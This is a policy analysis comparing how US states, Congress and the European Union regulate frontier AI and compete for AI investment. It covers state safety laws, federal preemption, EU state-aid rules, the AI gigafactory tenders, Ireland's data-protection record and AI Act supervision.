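None of these states can excuse a developer from another state's law. A company that trained a frontier model in Montana and sold it in New York would still have to report incidents to New York. Sandboxes and right-to-compute laws are therefore more likely to affect where companies build data centres or test products than how they make frontier models safe. The main exception is again a model that a company uses only internally.

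Colorado delayed its AI law under pressure, even though companies doing business in the state could not avoid the law by moving their headquarters elsewhere. The act, passed in 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried publicly about its effect on the industry, and technology companies lobbied for changes. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the law was also being fought over in court by October 2026.

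Critics of Colorado's AI act had a better argument in its burden on local businesses than in the threat of losing headquarters. The act put duties on local employers and lenders that used AI, and these businesses couldn't pass all of the cost to a developer in another state. Safety laws for frontier models avoid this problem because they apply only to a few developers.

Companies can also influence legislators without threatening to leave. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The group opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and it first set out to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Campaigns like these make it hard to tell to what extent competition between states weakens a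 bill, because a legislator might soften it to avoid attack ads even if no company could move.

### Whether Congress should override state laws

A federal law could end competition between states over AI rules by preempting (overriding) their laws. Similarly, California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois bill reserves the regulation of frontier models for the state rather than its cities.

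Supporters of preemption argue that different state laws slow developers down. So far the three frontier laws are so alike that a developer could satisfy most of their requirements with one framework, but will still face separate filings, fees and reporting systems. The differences could grow as more states pass laws, and they will affect more companies as more models cross the threshold. State AI laws also cover many other subjects, such as chatbots and hiring, where the cost of complying may be harder on small companies.

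There is also a democratic argument for preemption, since legislators in Illinois can impose costs on a company in San Francisco whose employees can't vote against them. A national legislature has to consider both the people a rule protects and the people who pay for it. A separate argument is that federal agencies have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state regulators lack.

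Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned in 2025 that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects the reasoning behind the ban, arguing that a temporary lead is not worth a permanent loss of safeguards because rivals catch up within months. Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation, but much of the evidence for this comes from environmental regulation, so it doesn't prove that AI rules place no burden on developers. Still, the three state laws mainly require documents, reports and audits, which seem unlikely to delay a frontier model by much.

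The case against preemption is that Congress has nothing in place to replace the state laws, so overriding them now would leave the United States with no binding rules written specifically for catastrophic risks from AI. Of the state laws, only California's is in force. States can also try different rules and learn from each other, as Illinois did by adding audits to California's model.

Congress and the White House have tried several ways to override the states:

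- In November 2025, Republicans in Congress again sought to block the enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
- In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.
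- In June 2026, the White House offered to support online safety laws in exchange for preemption, as described by Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.
- In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

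Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Congress has not passed it.

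Six months after the executive order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of losing federal money or being sued may still discourage a state from passing one.

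Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but think it could lead to a federal standard. SB 53 already allows for one, since it does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York can also accept a federal incident-reporting system that is at least as strict as their own. The Illinois bill would allow federal rules in place of the whole Act, but only if they included equivalent independent audits.

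### Whether developers spend more on safety

There is no good evidence yet that these laws have increased what developers spend on safety. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it doesn't require companies to report their safety budgets, staff or testing time. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A company's new framework may therefore describe work the company was already doing.

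The law could still change behaviour by making those promises enforceable. From 2026, California can fine a developer that ignores its own framework, and a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Enforcement may also encourage vague promises, because a developer could violate a commitment to two months of testing but probably not a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

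The fines are too small to change developers' behavior much on their own. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to the maximum fine of $1 million. If an extra month of testing cost $5 million, paying a single fine would be cheaper. The prospect of a lawsuit and bad publicity may matter more, especially to a company whose customers worry about safety.

Illinois's audits should produce better evidence from 2028. Auditors will have to describe any material failure to comply and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The audits will also add directly to spending, but this money will pay for checking safety work rather than doing more of it. The developer will choose and pay its auditor. The Illinois bill prohibits payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still have a motive to be lenient if it wants the contract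 again the following year.

To measure the laws' effect, researchers would need to know how much staff time, computing power and testing time developers devoted to safety before and after the laws began. They could then compare large frontier developers with those just below the revenue threshold. But so few companies are near the frontier that one developer's change of plan could decide the result. Safety spending may also rise because models are becoming more dangerous, so a large increase after 2026 would not prove that state laws caused it.

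## How EU member states compete for AI investment under EU rules

An EU member state usually needs the European Commission's permission to subsidise a data-centre company, because a subsidy that helps a company in Poland may harm its competitors in Spain. A US state needs only its own legislature's approval to offer such a company a tax break. The Commission also supervises the most capable AI models, so a national government can't attract their developers by promising lenient supervision. Member states still compete with cheap electricity, fast permits and, when the rules allow, very large subsidies.

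### What counts as state aid

A measure is state aid if it meets four conditions:

- It uses public money, which includes tax that a government chooses not to collect.
- It gives a company an advantage that the market would not.
- It favours some companies or industries over others.
- It could distort competition and affect trade between member states.

A tax exemption only for data centres, like Virginia's, would normally meet all four conditions for state aid. A low tax on every company's profits normally isn't aid, because it doesn't favour particular companies, so Ireland can charge most companies 12.5%, and the largest groups 15%, without approval. A government that buys computing time at the market price isn't giving aid either, since the seller gains no advantage.

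A government must notify the Commission of planned aid and wait for a decision. If it pays without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest. In 2016 the Commission found that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax benefits worth up to €13 billion. Ireland opposed recovering the money and appealed alongside Apple, but the EU's highest court ruled against them in 2024.

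Several exemptions from EU state aid rules matter for computing and chips. Governments can give a company up to €300,000 over three years without notifying the Commission, which is far too little for a data centre. A general exemption covers larger sums for research, training and investment in poorer regions. It excludes regional aid to a company that is moving the same activity from elsewhere in the European Economic Area. US states have no such direct ban on paying companies to relocate. EU governments can also fund joint projects "of common European interest". The Commission approved up to €8.1 billion for one on microelectronics in 2023 and €1.2 billion for one on cloud computing.

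Subsidies for large chip plants need individual approval from the European Commission. The Commission limits the subsidy to the funding gap, the amount by which a project's expected costs exceed its expected income. If a plant costs €10 billion and should earn €6 billion in today's money, the government can give at most €4 billion. The Commission is trying to estimate what the company would do without the subsidy, which US states struggle to do. But the company knows its prospects better than the Commission does, and it can make the gap look larger by forecasting low sales.

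In August 2024 the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for a chip plant in Dresden, which covers about half of the plant's cost. A joint venture between the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and three European companies owns the plant. The venture agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany, which gives it less reason to understate its expected profits when applying for aid. It also agreed to prioritise urgent European orders during a shortage. It planned to start production by the end of 2027. The plant will mainly supply carmakers and industry, so it will do little for frontier AI.

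Germany offered Intel almost €10 billion for a bigger project, a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel postponed it in 2024 and cancelled it in 2025. Germany lost time but not the money, because it had not yet paid the aid.

### How crisis rules favoured richer countries

The Commission relaxed its state aid rules during the pandemic and again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By January 2023 it had approved €672 billion of aid under the second set of crisis rules. Germany accounted for 53% of this and France for 24%, although they make up about 24% and 17% of the EU economy.

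These were ceilings on what governments could spend, and actual payments were much lower. Germany also had unusually high gas bills to cover. Still, the shares show that when the Commission gives every government the same permission to spend, countries with low debt can use it, and companies in countries with high debt may have to compete against subsidised rivals.

In March 2023, partly in response to new US subsidies, the European Commission let governments match the subsidies that an investor could get outside Europe for making products such as batteries and solar panels. The rule required most such projects to be in poorer regions or to involve several countries, and it prohibited aid that moved jobs between member states. It set a precedent for relaxing subsidy limits to compete with other continents, though it did not cover AI data centres.

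### How the AI gigafactories work

The EU has tried to avoid this imbalance in its main programme for AI computing, the AI gigafactories. In 2025, the Commission asked who might build one and received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest*, 2025). The respondents expected to buy at least three million processors. These were not formal applications, so they took little effort to submit.

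The formal contest opened on 30 July 2026 and is much smaller. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that runs shared supercomputers, will choose up to seven projects. Eighteen member states have signed a joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the projects into two groups, or lots, and measures their size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

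| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Would-be hosts | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

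The lists of hosts come from Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, which names eight more countries that will contribute money to Lot 1.

EU money adds up to €5 billion, and member states must at least match it, for the advertised total of €10 billion. But only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm. The rest depends on the EU's budget from 2028, which member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on.

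The public money pays for computing time over five years, starting when the site is ready. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of what the project spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a Lot 2 project would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment. The companies must pay for the buildings and running costs themselves. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this arrangement as guaranteed demand.

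At their minimum full size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone. If EuroHPC signs contracts in mid-2027 and construction takes the permitted 18 months, the first sites will open around the end of 2028. If the size of the world's largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, the largest by then would be about ten times the size of today's. Bidders may build more than the minimum, but the programme seems unlikely to change the pace of frontier AI.

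### Where the design limits rivalry, and where it invites it

A rich country can't easily outbid a poor one because its contribution must match the EU's. Portugal plans to spend up to €200 million of public money on a site at the port of Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). If Germany were willing to pay €500 million at the same stage, the EU would still pay €200 million for a site in either country. Germany would have to reduce its contribution to €200 million or spend the other €300 million on extra computing time under state aid rules.

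Countries also lose little if they fail to win a site. EuroHPC JU tells governments in its guidance that a country pays nothing towards a site of its own if none of its projects is selected, and may still buy computing time elsewhere. Shaanxi, by contrast, had already built its data centres when it failed to become a Chinese computing hub.

National governments have no vote on the winners, and EuroHPC told them not to discuss future bids with particular companies. These rules are meant to keep the decision out of national hands so that the matched money doesn't count as state aid. But the contest allows public bodies to join bids, which may weaken that separation, because a government that helps write a bid has reason to want it to win. Spain's bid, for example, comes from a group that includes the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and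 the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

Countries still compete because there are more would-be hosts than places. If each country won at most one site, at least one of the five countries in Lot 1 and two of the five in Lot 2 would miss out. A project also needs a financial commitment from its host country. The European Commission encourages governments to use EU regional funds for this, which should help poorer countries.

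Countries can share a project instead of competing for it. Stan (2026) reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton have formed a group with planned sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia, and a fourth in Sweden. When a project has one full-size site and some smaller ones, EuroHPC divides the EU's money in proportion to the number of chips at each. If a project had one site with 40,000 chips and another with 10,000, the first would get four-fifths of the money and the second one-fifth.

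### Who had bid by the deadline

The contest to host AI gigafactories was still open on 12 November 2026, its original deadline, and EuroHPC has published no list of bidders. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The absence of offers doesn't prove a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

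On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) set the deadline for Lot 1 bids at 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Anyone who had already bid in either lot had to bid again. El Derecho reported that by the end of November the Lot 2 deadline had been moved to 30 December to give bidders more time.

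Some German companies have doubts about the EU's AI gigafactory project. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) described Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits as competing for a site. Three months later, Telekom's chief executive set conditions for bidding because he thought the terms promised too little use of the capacity. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reported this and Telekom's decision to double the number of chips at its Munich data centre, where customers had already taken all the existing capacity. On 4 December, Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026) relayed a Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and Ionos had left another German consortium, led by the builder Hochtief.

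Telekom would bear most of the loss from an empty building, so its caution is unsurprising. It is expanding where it has customers but hesitating where it isn't sure of them, unlike the Chinese officials who built data centres for fear of falling behind.

The delays also have less encouraging causes. In *Sliby vs. realita*, Sedlák blamed bureaucracy for delaying the Czech plan. In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had demanded more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products. Making companies share the risk can prevent waste, but a programme may still move too slowly to be useful.

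### What countries offer outside the programme

Member states can attract large AI investments outside the gigafactories. At a Paris summit in February 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in AI, much of it from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. That is more than 1,000 times the €100 million of computing time France has committed to buy from a gigafactory. The pledges cover many years, and some of the projects may never happen or might have come to France anyway.

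France attracted data centres mainly by means other than grants. It has plentiful nuclear power, and the government identified 35 sites where it promised quicker permits and grid connections. It also taxes data centres' electricity at a reduced rate. In Spain, the region of Aragon has used a special planning procedure to approve Amazon's data centres faster.

Faster permits are generally not state aid, because they don't cost the government money. A strict limit on subsidies may therefore push countries to compete over planning rules instead. Critics of US federal pollution standards predicted a similar shift.

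Some governments have also withdrawn incentives or restricted new data centres. Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres in 2017 and restored the full rate in July 2023. Finland's government decided in 2025 to end a similar discount, under which data centres paid 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 2.24. For a site using 100 megawatts around the clock, the discount was worth about €19 million a year, twice what Virginia's new tax would cost a site of that size. The Netherlands restricted very large data centres to a few areas in 2022, and Ireland's grid operator has largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin.

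At Telekom's Munich site, German Economy Minister Katherina Reiche called computing power "the location factor of our time" and warned against the kind of opposition that data centres had met in the US midterm elections, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung.

### Who supervises AI companies

The AI Act gives the Commission sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

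These duties apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever it has its offices. Moving from Dublin to Berlin would not change its supervisor or its duties. A member state that wants to ease these duties for a developer has to persuade the rest of the EU to change the law.

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The final Act kept binding duties but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models. Governments that want to help a local company can therefore weaken a rule for the whole EU, even though no country can offer a weaker one by itself.

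National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including those that help employers choose staff or banks decide on loans. They also run regulatory sandboxes for testing new systems. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's advice in good faith won't be fined under the Act, though it remains liable for any harm it causes. Authorities in other member states should take a sandbox's final report into account. A lenient sandbox could therefore help a company across the EU, so governments might have a reason to offer one.

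### Whether Ireland has protected its technology companies

Ireland's record on data protection is the best available test of whether a host country is lenient with companies it depends on. Under the EU's data-protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads most cross-border cases involving that company. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok, that is the Irish Data Protection Commission. Ten corporate groups, most of them foreign, pay more than half of Ireland's corporate tax.

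Defenders of the Irish regulator reply that it has issued many of the largest fines in Europe, including the record €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023. But other countries' authorities can object to its draft decisions, and a joint board settles those disputes. In three of the best-known cases, the board forced Ireland to be tougher.

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
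| WhatsApp's privacy information, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, 2023 | €46–59 million | €390 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the US, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The record fine is therefore poor evidence that Ireland enforces the law strictly. Ireland did propose making Meta stop the transfers, which could have cost the company more than a fine, and argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate. The draft fines are still consistent with the suspicion that host countries enforce weakly, but they could also reflect a cautious reading of a new law.

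Ireland has since acted more firmly. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected that either draft decision was too lenient. In 2024 it took X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train the Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. Companies have appealed against most of the large fines, so Ireland has collected only a small part of the money.

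A company can also change which regulator oversees it by setting up in Ireland. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, OpenAI had no EU base, so any national authority could act alone. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users, which gave Ireland's regulator the lead in later cases. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to choose Dublin, so its motive is uncertain.

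The AI Act limits the power of the countries where AI developers are based, because no single national authority leads enforcement for most AI systems. Spain can restrict a dangerous hiring tool in Spain even if its developer is Irish. If another country objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. A weak authority could still miss problems that begin with a local developer, and many governments were late to appoint authorities.

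### The delays of 2026

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act rules that national authorities enforce. The duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to take effect in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Governments also got an extra year to set up their regulatory sandboxes.

The EU delayed some duties on AI partly because technical standards were not ready and partly to reduce the burden on companies competing with American and Chinese rivals. The delay applies equally in all 27 member states, so it is better evidence of a race between continents than of one between member states. It didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for catastrophic risks.

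The same changes expanded the Commission's direct supervision. It now generally oversees an AI system built on a general-purpose model when one company makes both, as with many popular chatbots. This leaves fewer important cases in which a host country could enforce the rules leniently.

### How the EU differs from China and the United States

| | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a subsidy | Central government | State legislators and governors | The Commission |
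| Who bears the loss if a data centre lacks customers | Often local state-owned firms and their lenders | Mostly its owner and lenders | Mostly the companies, for a gigafactory |
| Who sets safety rules for frontier models | National regulators | States, unless Congress overrides them | The EU as a whole |

China's central government has more power over local subsidies than the European Commission does, because it can also promote or dismiss the officials who offer them. But it often wants the same industries as its cities, so it doesn't reliably restrain them. The Commission is more independent of the companies and places that would benefit. But in a crisis, member states can press it to relax the rules for everyone, and the richest states then gain the most.

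A government's losses also depend on when it pays. A gigafactory receives public money only once it can supply computing time, so a government loses little if the companies never finish building it. Chip plants are riskier for governments, which may pay much of the cost before production begins. A government that buys a stake in the company, as Spain might, could lose that investment, as Chinese cities can.

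California had to weigh a safety law against the risk of losing the developers based there. No EU member state has to make that choice alone for frontier models. France and Germany can still ask for weaker rules, but any change they win will also apply to their rivals' developers.
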